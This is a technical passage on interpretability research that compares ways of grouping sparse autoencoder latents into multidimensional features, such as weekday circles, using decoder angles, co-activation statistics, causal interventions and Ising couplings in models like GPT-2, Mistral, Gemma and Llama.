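The 25 other clusters near the top could be real multidimensional features that nobody recognises, or they could be scoring errors, and we can't tell from the ranking which they are. To find out, we would need to test the scores on clusters whose status is already known, including some that are definitely not single features. The three circles are all positive examples, so they show that the scores rank some good clusters highly, but not how many bad clusters also rank highly or how many good ones rank low.

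Even as positive examples, the circles are limited, because the team chose them by looking for rings and a ring scores well on both indices. No line passes close to many of its points, and no rotation makes its coordinates independent. The agreement between the scores and human judgment is therefore partly specific to this shape, and other irreducible features could score much worse. For example, a feature whose points fill a disc evenly is, strictly speaking, irreducible, but its coordinates are only weakly dependent, so its separability index would be low.

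The score could also be high for a cluster that is separable by the definition. Suppose a cluster contains latents for two circular features that are often active on the same tokens but vary independently, with one circle in the plane of components 1 and 2 and the other in the plane of components 3 and 4. By the definition, this cluster is separable, since one circle can be $a$ and the other $b$. But the program only splits each plane into two single dimensions and never compares one plane with another. It would find a good circle in two of the four planes, and the average could well be higher than for a cluster with only one circle.

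The scores should work better if the two features never occur together. When only the second feature is active, nothing spreads the points out in the first feature's plane, so they bunch around one spot. One band can cover that spot, so the mixture index rises and the cluster drops in the ranking.

Averaging can also worsen a real feature's score. The weekday circle is clear in components 2 and 3, but its score includes three other planes, where the points need not form a circle. If a feature occupies only one of the four planes, its score depends largely on what else is in the cluster.

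### Testing whether the model uses the plane

The scores describe how points are distributed, and a model might never use a pattern that is easy to see in its activations. Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on what the model does. Take a set of prompts and let $x_j$ be the activation vector for prompt $j$. Let $M$ now stand for the rest of the model, and let $h$ read off the answer from its output. A subspace with projection matrix $P$ counts as a representation of what the prompts ask about if, for every pair of prompts,

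$$h\big(M((I-P)\,x_j + P\,x_{j'})\big) = h\big(M(x_{j'})\big)$$

In other words, replacing only the part of $x_j$ in the subspace with the corresponding part of $x_{j'}$ makes the model give the answer to prompt $j'$. The representation is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular parts that the rest of the model can process separately, so that adding the two outputs gives the same answer as processing the parts together. The team did not make this their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search through clusters, but their experiments on weekdays and months use a similar idea.

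The prompts ask for calendar arithmetic, such as "Two days from Monday is" or "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven durations give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations give 144 month prompts. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Neither model could do the same sums when they were written as plain modular arithmetic. Mistral got every weekday prompt right when the duration was one or two days, but got all seven wrong when it was seven days and the answer was the starting day.

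GPT-2 got 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts right, about as many as it would by guessing. It has the circles but cannot do the task, so this experiment cannot show whether it uses them. The paper ranks clusters only in GPT-2 and intervenes only on Mistral and Llama, so no cluster has both a rank and a causal test.

To intervene, the researchers first need to find the circle in the activations. They take the activation vector at the day's token for each prompt and reduce it to its top five principal components with a matrix $W$. They then fit a circular probe, which is a linear map $P$ from those five numbers to two. (This $P$ is different from the projection above.) The fit brings each prompt as close as possible to its day's place on a circle:

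$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_j \big\lVert P' W x_j - \mathrm{circle}(\alpha_j) \big\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos \tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\big)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the number of the day in prompt $j$. For months, 12 replaces 7.

The intervention then changes the day from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$. It starts from the average activation vector $\bar{x}$ over all the prompts and moves it within the plane of the circle to the position of the new day:

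$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^{\top} P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - P W \bar{x}\big)$$

$P^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $P$, maps a position on the circle back to five principal components, and $W^{\top}$ maps these to a full activation vector. The intervention sets everything outside the plane to its average because the model may also store the original day there and could otherwise recover the old answer. The duration is on an earlier token, so the model can still use it.

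The researchers ran the intervention on each prompt with each of the other days, which makes 294 cases for weekdays. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, where a logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token. A negative difference means the model now scores the new answer higher. Across both models and both tasks, changing the circle in the early layers had almost the same effect as replacing the entire layer's activation with the one for the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the top five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, by which point the model has copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

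Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions that no real day occupies, on a grid of 100 angles and distances from the centre between 0 and 2. When they did this in layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answers indicated that it reads the day from the angle. Finding the angle requires both coordinates, so this is the most direct evidence that the two dimensions work together as one feature.

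### The plane from the cluster against a fitted probe

In these experiments, the team found the circle by fitting a probe to labelled days. To test the clustering itself, they took the plane of the second and third principal components of the weekday cluster from Mistral's layer 8 SAE. The layer 8 activations for the weekday prompts formed a circle of days when projected onto this plane. The team then fitted a circular probe inside the plane and repeated the intervention with it.

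At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01 with the plane from the cluster and −2.58 with the probe fitted directly to the top five components. This means that the model typically gave the new answer about 7 times the probability of the old one with the plane, and about 13 times with the probe. The plane was somewhat less effective, but the team found it without the weekday labels, which they used only afterwards to work out which direction in the plane corresponds to which day.

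The two probes differed much more when the team moved them to other layers without refitting. Neighbouring layers usually have similar representations, so a probe that had found the model's own weekday plane should still work there. At layer 6, the probe fitted directly at layer 8 had an average difference of 0.029, so the intervention no longer moved the model towards the new answer. The plane from the cluster gave −2.32, or about 10 times the probability for the new answer. Engels and colleagues call this "intriguing evidence" that the SAE may be finding truer, or at least more robust, features than their probe.

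A simpler explanation for the probe's failure at layer 6 may be its narrow training data. Its five principal components come from 49 prompts with nearly identical wording, and much of the variation in the activations for these prompts comes from the duration, not the day. A probe fitted in that space can rely on details of layer 8 that help with these prompts but do not carry over. The SAE learned its directions from more than a billion tokens of varied text, so they are less likely to depend on such details. A probe fitted on days in ordinary sentences would have been a stronger baseline.

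Even so, the result is good evidence that Mistral uses the weekday plane. The cluster was built only from the angles between decoder vectors, yet changing the two dimensions it led to, with everything else set to its average, is enough to change which day the model outputs.

The intervention confirms the plane but is much less informative about which latents belong in the cluster. Any two weekday latents span the plane if their decoder vectors lie in it and aren't parallel, so a cluster that missed half of the weekday latents might have given nearly the same result. Extra latents could also go unnoticed, because the test keeps only two principal components and discards the rest.

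Engels and colleagues did not run this comparison on any other cluster. They showed that Mistral and Llama use a circle for months, but they found that circle with a fitted probe, not with the plane of Mistral's month cluster. The GPT-2 clusters that ranked above the weekdays would be harder to test this way, because an intervention needs a task that depends on the feature, and choosing that task requires some idea of what the feature represents.

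## Grouping latents by how often they fire together

Clustering by angle misses latents that are at right angles to each other but together span a circle. Counting how often latents fire together should find them. Researchers have tried this since 2024, and their results depended on the similarity measure they computed from the counts and, even more, on whether they counted over single tokens or whole passages.

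### Four measures from the same counts

Take two latents, $i$ and $j$, and run the SAE on $N$ tokens. Both latents fire on $n_{11}$ of the tokens, only $i$ fires on $n_{10}$, only $j$ on $n_{01}$, and neither on $n_{00}$. These counts form a two-by-two table, and the common measures of co-activation reduce the table to one number in different ways:

$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}, \qquad P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}$$

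$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{n_{11}\,N}{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{11}+n_{01})}$$

$$\varphi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

The Jaccard similarity $J$ of two latents is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The conditional probability $P(j \mid i)$ is the share of $i$'s tokens on which $j$ also fires, and it can be very different from $P(i \mid j)$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the number of joint firings and the number expected if the latents were independent, so it is 0 at chance and rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. The phi coefficient $\varphi$ is the Pearson correlation between two binary variables, here whether each latent fires.

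The table below applies the measures to five invented pairs of latents, each counted over 10,000 tokens.

| Pair | Both | Only $i$ | Only $j$ | Neither | $J$ | $P(j \mid i)$ | PMI | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents that span one feature | 80 | 20 | 20 | 9,880 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 6.3 | 0.80 |
| A Monday latent and a latent for any weekday | 100 | 0 | 600 | 9,300 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 0.37 |
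| A rare latent and one that fires on most tokens | 90 | 10 | 8,910 | 990 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Monday and Thursday latents that never overlap | 0 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −∞ | −0.01 |
| Two very rare latents that coincide once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9,997 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 11.3 | 0.50 |

All four measures give the spanning pair a high score, but their scores for the other pairs differ. Conditional probability is higher for the latent that fires on most tokens (0.90) than for a real partner (0.80), so it would add that latent to every group. PMI gives its highest score to the last pair, based on a single token. Jaccard similarity gives the Monday and weekday latents a lower score because the weekday latent is more common, even though the Monday latent never fires without it.

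The Monday and Thursday latents are the hardest case because the sign that they belong to the same feature is that they never fire together. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 1% of tokens would coincide only once in 10,000 tokens on average, so a count of zero is weak evidence of exclusion unless the sample is large. Phi also cannot fall below about −0.01 for latents this rare. Detecting exclusion therefore takes far more text than detecting co-activation. Even ordinary pairwise counts can be too noisy. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which uses phi to look for related latents, reports wide confidence intervals from 5 million tokens on an SAE with 65,536 latents.

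### Lobes: counting over passages

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025, first posted in October 2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues asked whether latents that fire in the same texts also have similar decoder vectors. They were drawing an analogy with brains, where neurons with similar functions tend to sit close together. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The SAE reads layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and an average of 41 latents are active on each token.

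The researchers ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through the model. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document and split them into blocks of 256. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block, even if they fired a hundred words apart. From these counts, without using the decoder vectors, they computed a similarity for every pair of latents. They then applied spectral clustering, the method that Engels and colleagues used on cosine similarities in GPT-2.

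With two clusters, which the team calls lobes, the latents split into one group that fires mainly on code and mathematics and another mainly on English text. With three, the English lobe split into latents for short messages and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and latents for scientific papers. To label the lobes, the team ran another 10,000 documents and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block.

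Li and colleagues compared phi and Jaccard with three other measures. The Dice coefficient, $2J/(1+J)$, always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient is the number of blocks on which both latents fire divided by the number on which the rarer one fires, so it is 0.90 for the rare latent and the near-universal one in the table above. The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks on which the two latents agree, including blocks where neither fires, so it is high for any two rare latents. Li and colleagues found the lobe for code and mathematics with all five measures. The lobes they found with phi best matched the decoder vectors.

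There were two checks against the decoder vectors:

- The researchers clustered the latents a second time, by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, and measured how much information one set of cluster labels gave about the other. They corrected this score for chance agreement and compared it with the scores they got after shuffling the labels.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder vector, tested it on the 20% of latents they had held back, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on random directions.

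The results for phi were 954 standard deviations above the first baseline and 74 above the second. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the groups agree. With 16,000 latents, scores from shuffled labels barely vary, so even modest agreement can be hundreds of standard deviations above them. According to the abstract, the finding also holds only for lobes at a "coarse enough scale". A weekday circle, with perhaps ten latents, is far below that scale.

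A lobe is very different from the clusters in the previous sections. Three lobes divide about 16,000 latents, so the average lobe has more than 5,000, while an activation vector in Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 entries. A set that large can't be the latents of one low-dimensional feature. It is closer to a subject area, with thousands of features that tend to appear in the same kind of document. Li and colleagues don't present lobes as features, and they did not rebuild activations from a lobe to look for a shape. Their result is relevant to grouping because the angles between decoder vectors agree with how often latents fire together at the level of broad topics. This could be because activations on code differ from activations on English in some shared direction, in which case many code latents would have decoder vectors that lean towards it.

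### What the window changes

Asking for three clusters guarantees large groups, but a finer clustering of the same counts would still have grouped latents by the passages they appear in. A latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, scattered at random, appears in about 23% of 256-token blocks. Two unrelated latents like this would share one token in a million but about 5% of blocks, so their Jaccard similarity would be 0.0005 on tokens and 0.13 on blocks. Subtracting the chance level, as phi does, therefore matters much more with blocks, which may be why phi did best in the comparison.

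The window also changes which latents are linked. A latent for Monday and one for Thursday may never fire on the same token, but they fire in the same timetables and news reports. Counting over passages can therefore link latents that cover different parts of a feature without overlapping, which counting over tokens misses. But timetables also contain opening hours, room numbers and the word "meeting", so passage counts also link the Monday latent to latents for those, and the resulting group reflects what a text is about.

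Counting how often latents fire on the same token links latents that represent information about the same position in the text. This works for latents that together span a feature, but for latents that tile a feature, it works only if neighbouring latents overlap. Token counts also link latents for separate properties of one word, such as which day it names and whether it starts a sentence.

### Clusters from single tokens

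In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often latents fire together on the same token. They studied SAEs for GPT-2 small, including seven at layer 8 that range from 768 to 49,152 latents, and Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as firing only if its activation was above 1.5, to reduce noise.

To build clusters, the researchers linked every pair of latents and set each link's strength to the pair's Jaccard similarity. This produced a dense graph with very many weak links. They then removed links below a threshold and raised the threshold until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents then had no links, and the rest formed small clusters. In Gemma, the start-of-text token activated so many latents together that the threshold ended up very high, so the researchers excluded special tokens from the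 counts.

To see what a cluster represents, they collected tokens on which its latents fire, listed the latents' activations on each token, and applied PCA to these lists. Unlike the points Engels and colleagues rebuilt, these lists don't include the decoder vectors, so the plots show only how the activations vary together.

#### Comparison with chance and the effect of width

For each pair of latents, the team compared the rate of joint firing with the rate expected if the two were independent, $p(i)\,p(j)$, the same baseline that PMI uses. The observed rates were more spread out than the expected ones. Many pairs fired together much less often than chance, and a smaller number more often. The team built the clusters from Jaccard similarity alone.

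Joint firing became steadily rarer as the SAEs grew, but much of this decline would be expected by chance. In GPT-2, the number of latents active on a token levels off at around 30, so doubling the number of latents halves how often an average latent fires and cuts the chance rate of joint firing to a quarter. It is more informative that pairs firing together more often than chance also became less common, and that the clusters became smaller and fewer. The comparison of cluster sizes is somewhat indirect, because the threshold was set separately for each SAE.

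Clarke and colleagues find the trend reassuring because it suggests that latents in large SAEs can mostly be interpreted one at a time. But an SAE that tiles a feature more finely would show the same trend. As each latent covers a narrower range of values, fewer of them fire on any one token, so the latents of one feature co-activate less even though the feature is unchanged. Tiling would also produce many pairs that co-activate less than chance, although latents for unrelated kinds of text would do so too. A falling rate of co-activation can mean that the latents have become independent, or that co-activation has become a worse way to find latents of the same feature.

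#### Weekdays, quantities and missing latents

One cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 contains eight latents for the days of the week. When the team plotted the cluster's second and third principal components, the days formed a ring in the correct order, as Engels and colleagues had also found. In the cluster's graph, a hub latent is linked to seven others, one for each day. The hub fires on day names with no space in front of them, such as a "Monday" that opens a line. On its own it looks like another Tuesday latent, and its role became clear only from the latents it fires with.

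The day latents are described as firing only on their own days. If that were strictly true, the seven days would lie on perpendicular axes in the plot, all equally far apart, and nothing would make PCA place them in order. The order must come from weaker activations on other days, perhaps ones below the 1.5 threshold for being counted. So the cluster can be found from the counts, but the circle depends on activation strengths, which the counts leave out.

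Whether a day name follows a space has little to do with which day it is, so the cluster probably combines two features that are separable by Engels and colleagues' definition. Yet the cluster depends on its hub, the latent for the spacing feature, to connect the days to one another. A similar cluster for months has the same kind of hub but lacks the SAE's May latent, which is isolated in the graph. "May" is also a common verb, and if the latent sometimes fires on the verb, its Jaccard similarity to the hub would fall.

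Another cluster, in layer 12 of Gemma, fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. Its hub is active in every such phrase, and other latents respond to "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" latents are both active, the phrase is usually something like "most of". It tends to be "many of" if the "some of" latent is stronger, and "almost all of" if the "all of" latent is stronger. The two overlapping latents thus cover a range of amounts, as they would when tiling a continuous feature. A sparser SAE for the same layer, with 22 latents active per token instead of 80, had a similar cluster with more distinct categories, so the overlap depends partly on how the SAE was trained.

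Latents can also fire together for other reasons. Five GPT-2 latents respond to different uses of "how", as in "how are you?" and "how difficult this is". More than one of them fires when the use is unclear, as in "how I train you", which could begin a question or be part of a statement. The researchers suggest that such clusters might measure the model's uncertainty about a word's meaning. The latents might also fire together only because the SAE has no latent for the cases in between.

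The clearest conflict between grouping by decoder angle and grouping by co-firing involves the number words in layer 0 of Gemma. One cluster covers "two" to "ten" but leaves out "one". The authors trained a linear probe to find the direction that represents number words, and the latent for "one" had the decoder vector most similar to that direction. They conclude that the clustering made no error, because this latent rarely fires with the others. But for anyone trying to recover the whole feature, the cluster lacks a latent that comparing directions would have found.

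The team found these examples by eye. In Gemma, they looked through plots of clusters with five to seven latents and picked out the interpretable ones. They also report that clusters in Gemma were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2. The study shows that token counts can be used to find meaningful groups, but not how often this works.

### Shapes from activations alone

A plot of activations leaves out the decoder vectors, which raises the question of where the shape of a feature comes from. Suppose a cluster $C$ rebuilds two inputs $x$ and $x'$, and let $\Delta_i = f_i(x) - f_i(x')$ be the difference in the activation of latent $i$. The squared distance between the rebuilt points is

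$$\lVert r_C(x) - r_C(x') \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j \in C} \Delta_i\,\Delta_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

If seven latents each fire on a different day with equal strength, the distance between two days depends only on the angle between their decoder vectors, so the directions alone produce the ring. If the decoder vectors are orthonormal, the squared distance reduces to $\sum_i \Delta_i^2$, and the shape depends only on how the activations overlap.

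Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for the second possibility in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that a model's representations are sums of one-dimensional "atomic" features, which large enough SAEs should recover. Circles and other curved shapes look like evidence against this, so the researchers tried to reproduce such shapes from the activations of a few latents, ignoring the decoder vectors.

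The researchers used an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on the outputs of Google's gemini-embedding-2. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, so the counting window is the entire input. They recorded the activations of twelve month-related latents on the 366 dates of the year, written as a month and a day, and applied PCA to the 366-by-12 table. They did the same with eight colour-related latents on 374 colours written as six-character hex codes. In both cases, the plot from the few latents recovered the shape that PCA found in the original 3,072-dimensional embeddings.

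The colour latents also respond to matching colours in ordinary text and in paintings, so they don't merely detect patterns in the codes. But the researchers chose both the latents and the colour filter by exploratory inspection. The filter kept only fairly bright and saturated colours, which removed about half of the 765 distinct codes. The experiment therefore shows that a good group of latents exists, but not whether a procedure could find it without knowing the answer in advance.

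Peng and colleagues say that the shapes in their plots arise purely from correlated activations and not from related directions. This is true by construction, because the calculation never uses the decoder vectors, so it doesn't show that the twelve month latents have unrelated decoder vectors. That would need a separate measurement. Their closest test is on latents for words that begin with particular letters, such as "ab" or "ap". The median cosine similarity between these latents was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. They suggest that small SAEs mix a shared parent feature into the directions of its children, and that larger SAEs separate them.

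If the same holds for calendar latents, clustering by angle would work worse as SAEs grow, because the similar directions it relies on would disappear. Firing patterns would then be the main evidence for which latents belong together. This is speculative, since letter prefixes do not form a circle and the experiments covered only embedding models. Latents can also fire together without sharing a multidimensional feature. In the same SAE, the researchers used correlated activations to extract 114,762 pairs of a broad latent and a narrower one, such as "Food" and "Potatoes", which fire together because one concept includes the other.

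Bhalla and colleagues point out that raw co-activation doesn't distinguish latents of one feature from latents for concepts that merely appear together. A two-by-two table can't separate the two cases because it leaves out any third latent that might explain why the pair fires together. Ising couplings are meant to address this by estimating the link between two latents while accounting for all the others.

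## Ising couplings on synthetic manifolds and on Llama 3.1 8B

In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues proposed grouping latents with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They fit the model to the firing patterns of all the latents at once. Each pair gets a coupling, which measures how strongly one latent's firing predicts the other's when all other latents stay the same. They tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the correct groups, and then on SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

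### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

The method rests on an assumption about how a model builds its activation vectors. Each feature has a manifold, which is a smooth shape such as a line, a circle or the surface of a sphere, and the manifold lies in a small subspace. Only a few features are present on any one token, and the activation vector is the sum of one point from each of their manifolds:

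$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that are present and $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of feature $i$. Bhalla and colleagues call this an additive mixture of manifolds. Michaud and colleagues use a similar formula that gives each feature a subspace, while the mixture also specifies the feature's shape within that subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same model as a hypothesis about how features combine, without claiming that real activations fit it exactly.

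A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its embedding dimension is the dimension of the subspace it spans. A circle and a helix both have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the circle has an embedding dimension of 2 and the helix has one of 3. The embedding dimension determines how many latents are needed to span the feature.

Older methods for finding subspaces don't apply directly because activations are sums of features. Subspace clustering, for example, groups data points and assumes that each belongs to one subspace. But an activation on the word "lundi" might contain one feature for the day, one for the French language and one for the position in the sentence, so it belongs to several subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents instead of data points.

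This works only because an SAE's decoder also adds its latents together, so leaving out the latents of other features leaves the contribution of one. Some dictionaries instead treat their entries as points and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of them. The team shows that these entries lie near sums of features, such as Monday plus French plus the start of a sentence, and not near the manifold of any single feature. Because no entry belongs to one feature, grouping entries can't isolate a feature.

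### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, or spanning, a fixed set of latents fires on every point, and the set is about as large as the embedding dimension. In shattering, each latent fires on its own small patch, and the patches barely overlap. In dilution, several latents fire on each point, the active set changes gradually along the manifold, and the total number of latents is much larger than the embedding dimension. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

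The team proves that capture follows if $k$ decoder vectors span the feature's $k$-dimensional subspace and every pair of decoder vectors in the SAE has an absolute cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a circle. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search that picks latents one at a time.

Real SAEs break the second condition. For example, Engels and colleagues built clusters from similar decoder vectors in Mistral 7B. The theorem therefore describes when capture is possible, but it is little help in predicting whether a trained SAE will achieve it.

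Another obstacle is that latent activations cannot be negative. Suppose a circle is centred on zero and present on only a few inputs, so that the bias cannot shift it. Two latents can reconstruct only the points between their decoder vectors, and they explain less than 75% of the circle's variance wherever they point, whereas three latents spaced 120° apart can reconstruct all of it. More generally, a manifold that surrounds zero in $k$ dimensions needs at least $k+1$ latents, so using slightly more latents than the embedding dimension is not necessarily a sign of dilution.

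### What a coupling measures

The model records only whether each latent fires. It sets $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not, and gives each firing pattern a probability:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ is the field of latent $i$ and accounts for how often the latent fires overall. $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between latents $i$ and $j$. Its meaning is clearer from the chance that one latent fires given the state of all the others:

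$$\log \frac{p(s_i = 1 \mid \text{rest})}{p(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big)$$

If latent $j$ switches from off to on, the right side changes by $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds that latent $i$ fires by $e^2$, or about 7, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor. If the coupling is zero, latent $j$ gives no information about latent $i$ beyond what the other latents provide.

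An invented example shows how Ising couplings differ from co-firing counts. Suppose one latent fires on recipes, which make up 10% of the tokens. An instruction latent and a list latent each fire on half of the recipe tokens and 1% of the rest, independently of each other within each group. These two fire together about seven times as often as chance predicts, and their phi coefficient is 0.39. But their coupling is zero, because the recipe latent explains the whole association. The coupling between the recipe latent and either of the others is about 1.15.

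A latent that fires on nearly every input gets a large field, and its couplings can stay near zero because its firing does little to predict any other latent's firing.

Couplings also help identify latents that never fire together. When two such latents are rare, phi stays close to zero, but their coupling can be strongly negative. Conditioning on the other latents also makes the exclusion easier to detect. Suppose seven latents each fire on a different day of the week, each on 1% of tokens, and an eighth fires on all seven days. Among tokens where the eighth is active, the Monday latent fires on one in seven, so its absence whenever the Thursday latent fires is easier to notice. If the Monday and Thursday latents were independent among those tokens, they would fire together about 14 times as often as two unrelated latents that each fire on 1% of all tokens.

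This is why Bhalla and colleagues count negative couplings as evidence that latents belong together. In capture, the latents of one feature fire together and have positive couplings. In shattering, they exclude one another and have negative couplings. Dilution produces both, since latents that cover the same region fire together and latents that cover distant regions do not. For a group $G$, the team summarises the pattern with the average sign of its couplings:

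$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b \,\in\, G} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab})$$

A small group with $\rho$ near 1 suggests capture, a large group with $\rho$ near −1 suggests shattering, and a large group with $\rho$ in between suggests dilution. The boundary depends on a threshold that the researcher chooses. For ten latents around a circle, if each latent has positive couplings with its two nearest neighbors and negative couplings with the rest, $\rho$ is −0.56. If the positive couplings extend to its four nearest neighbors, $\rho$ is −0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, the first circle would be classified as shattered and the second as diluted, although they differ only in how wide the latents' arcs are.

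Two latents can have a non-zero coupling without sharing a feature. The model can account only for causes that the latents represent. If no latent represented recipes, for example, the latents for instructions and lists would have a positive coupling. Some separate concepts are also directly associated, and adding a third latent would not remove that association. Using couplings can remove many false links, but it cannot distinguish a shared manifold from other kinds of direct dependence.

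### From couplings to groups

Fitting the model exactly would require a sum over all $2^{512}$ possible firing patterns of the 512 latents. The team instead maximises the pseudo-likelihood, which is the product of each latent's probability given all the others. This avoids the sum and amounts to predicting each latent from the rest, with the coupling from $i$ to $j$ forced to equal the coupling from $j$ to $i$.

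A penalty on the couplings keeps the fit from treating coincidences as links. The team sets the penalty's strength with the extended Bayesian information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of couplings. This follows IsingFit, an existing procedure for building networks from binary data.

The Louvain method then groups the latents by dividing their network into communities. The links in this network are the absolute values of the couplings, so strong exclusion links two latents as firmly as strong co-activation does. The method starts with each latent in its own community and moves latents between communities as long as this strengthens the links inside communities relative to what the latents' overall link strength would predict. It then merges each community into one node and repeats. The number of groups does not have to be known in advance.

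Finally, the team applies PCA to each group's latent activations and looks for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which would suggest a low-dimensional feature. They say this check is needed in the dilution regime, where the communities are less distinct. It would work poorly for a perfectly shattered feature. If seven latents each fire on a different day of the week, equally often and equally strongly, their activations vary by the same amount in six directions, so there is no drop after the second component. The circle is only in the decoder vectors, which this check doesn't use.

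The procedure has two other weaknesses. First, Louvain puts each latent in exactly one community, so a latent that responds to two features can be grouped with only one of them. Second, the theorem that links zero couplings to independence requires every firing pattern to have nonzero probability. A TopK SAE, which keeps the $K$ largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero, violates this because patterns with more or fewer than $K$ active latents never occur. When one latent fires, fewer of the others can, which can create negative couplings between unrelated latents. This effect should matter most when $K$ is small.

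The compute needed also grows quickly with the number of latents. An SAE with 512 latents has about 131,000 pairs, and one with 32,768 has about 537 million. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, list "extra compute" among the disadvantages of regrouping latents this way.

### The synthetic test

For the synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues made 48 manifolds from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. Each type had six versions, differing in size or proportions. The team centred each manifold on zero, rescaled it so that large shapes would not dominate the training loss, and placed it at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space.

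Each data point was a sum of points from a few randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points, using nine values of $K$ from 3 to 25, and evaluated them on a million new points that each combined four manifolds.

To measure how well the SAE captured a manifold, they took the points where the manifold was present and chose latents one at a time to explain its contribution. At each step they picked the latent whose decoder vector explained the most remaining variance, then removed the part it explained. They rebuilt the contribution from the chosen latents, using the SAE's own activations, and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variance that this reconstruction explained. An $R^2$ near 1 with only as many latents as the manifold's embedding dimension means the SAE has captured the manifold.

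The SAEs captured manifolds best at an intermediate sparsity and passed through all three regimes as $K$ changed. In the matrix of couplings, latents of the same manifold formed clean blocks for $K$ between about 8 and 16. At lower $K$ the blocks were weak because manifolds shared latents, and at higher $K$ they broke up because the SAE spread each manifold over too many latents.

The position of this range makes sense. The 48 manifolds have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so four of them together occupy about 10.5 dimensions. An SAE with roughly that many active latents can describe all four in full. With only three, it can't use a separate latent for each manifold, so it has to use latents that represent combinations of them.

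This weakens the support for treating negative couplings as evidence. They matter most to the method at low $K$, where latents for different parts of a manifold rarely fire together, but the blocks were weak there. The clean blocks appeared where the SAE had enough active latents for its groups to fire together. The test therefore supports positive couplings well and negative ones much less, although this may be due more to the small $K$ than to the Ising model. A fairer test of shattering would use points with only one or two manifolds, so that each could have its own latent even at $K = 3$.

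The synthetic data are also easier than a language model's activations because the 128 available dimensions have room for all 48 manifolds, whose embedding dimensions add up to about 126. The manifolds' subspaces still overlap somewhat because their orientations are random. In a language model, interference from superposition would add links that this test does not contain.

### Many partial latents in Llama 3.1 8B

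The team then trained SAEs of five designs on the layer 19 activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which have 4,096 entries. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens from the Pile. For their main analysis, the team kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

To obtain features with known values, they wrote or collected nine sets of prompts and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token. One set had 420 prompts that gave a time and a day of the week, and others had 199 about years, 150 about temperatures in Fahrenheit, 99 about ages and about 900 that gave the hex code of a colour. The remaining four covered geographical coordinates, formality, sentence length and political bias. In PCA plots, the days formed a circle and the years a helix, while temperature and age each formed a line.

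The researchers repeated the search for the latents that best describe each manifold. The variance explained rose as they added latents and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. Because activations can't be negative, one extra latent is needed, but this is too few to account for the gap. They therefore concluded that the SAEs were in the dilution regime, with each latent describing a local patch and added latents filling in the manifold piece by piece.

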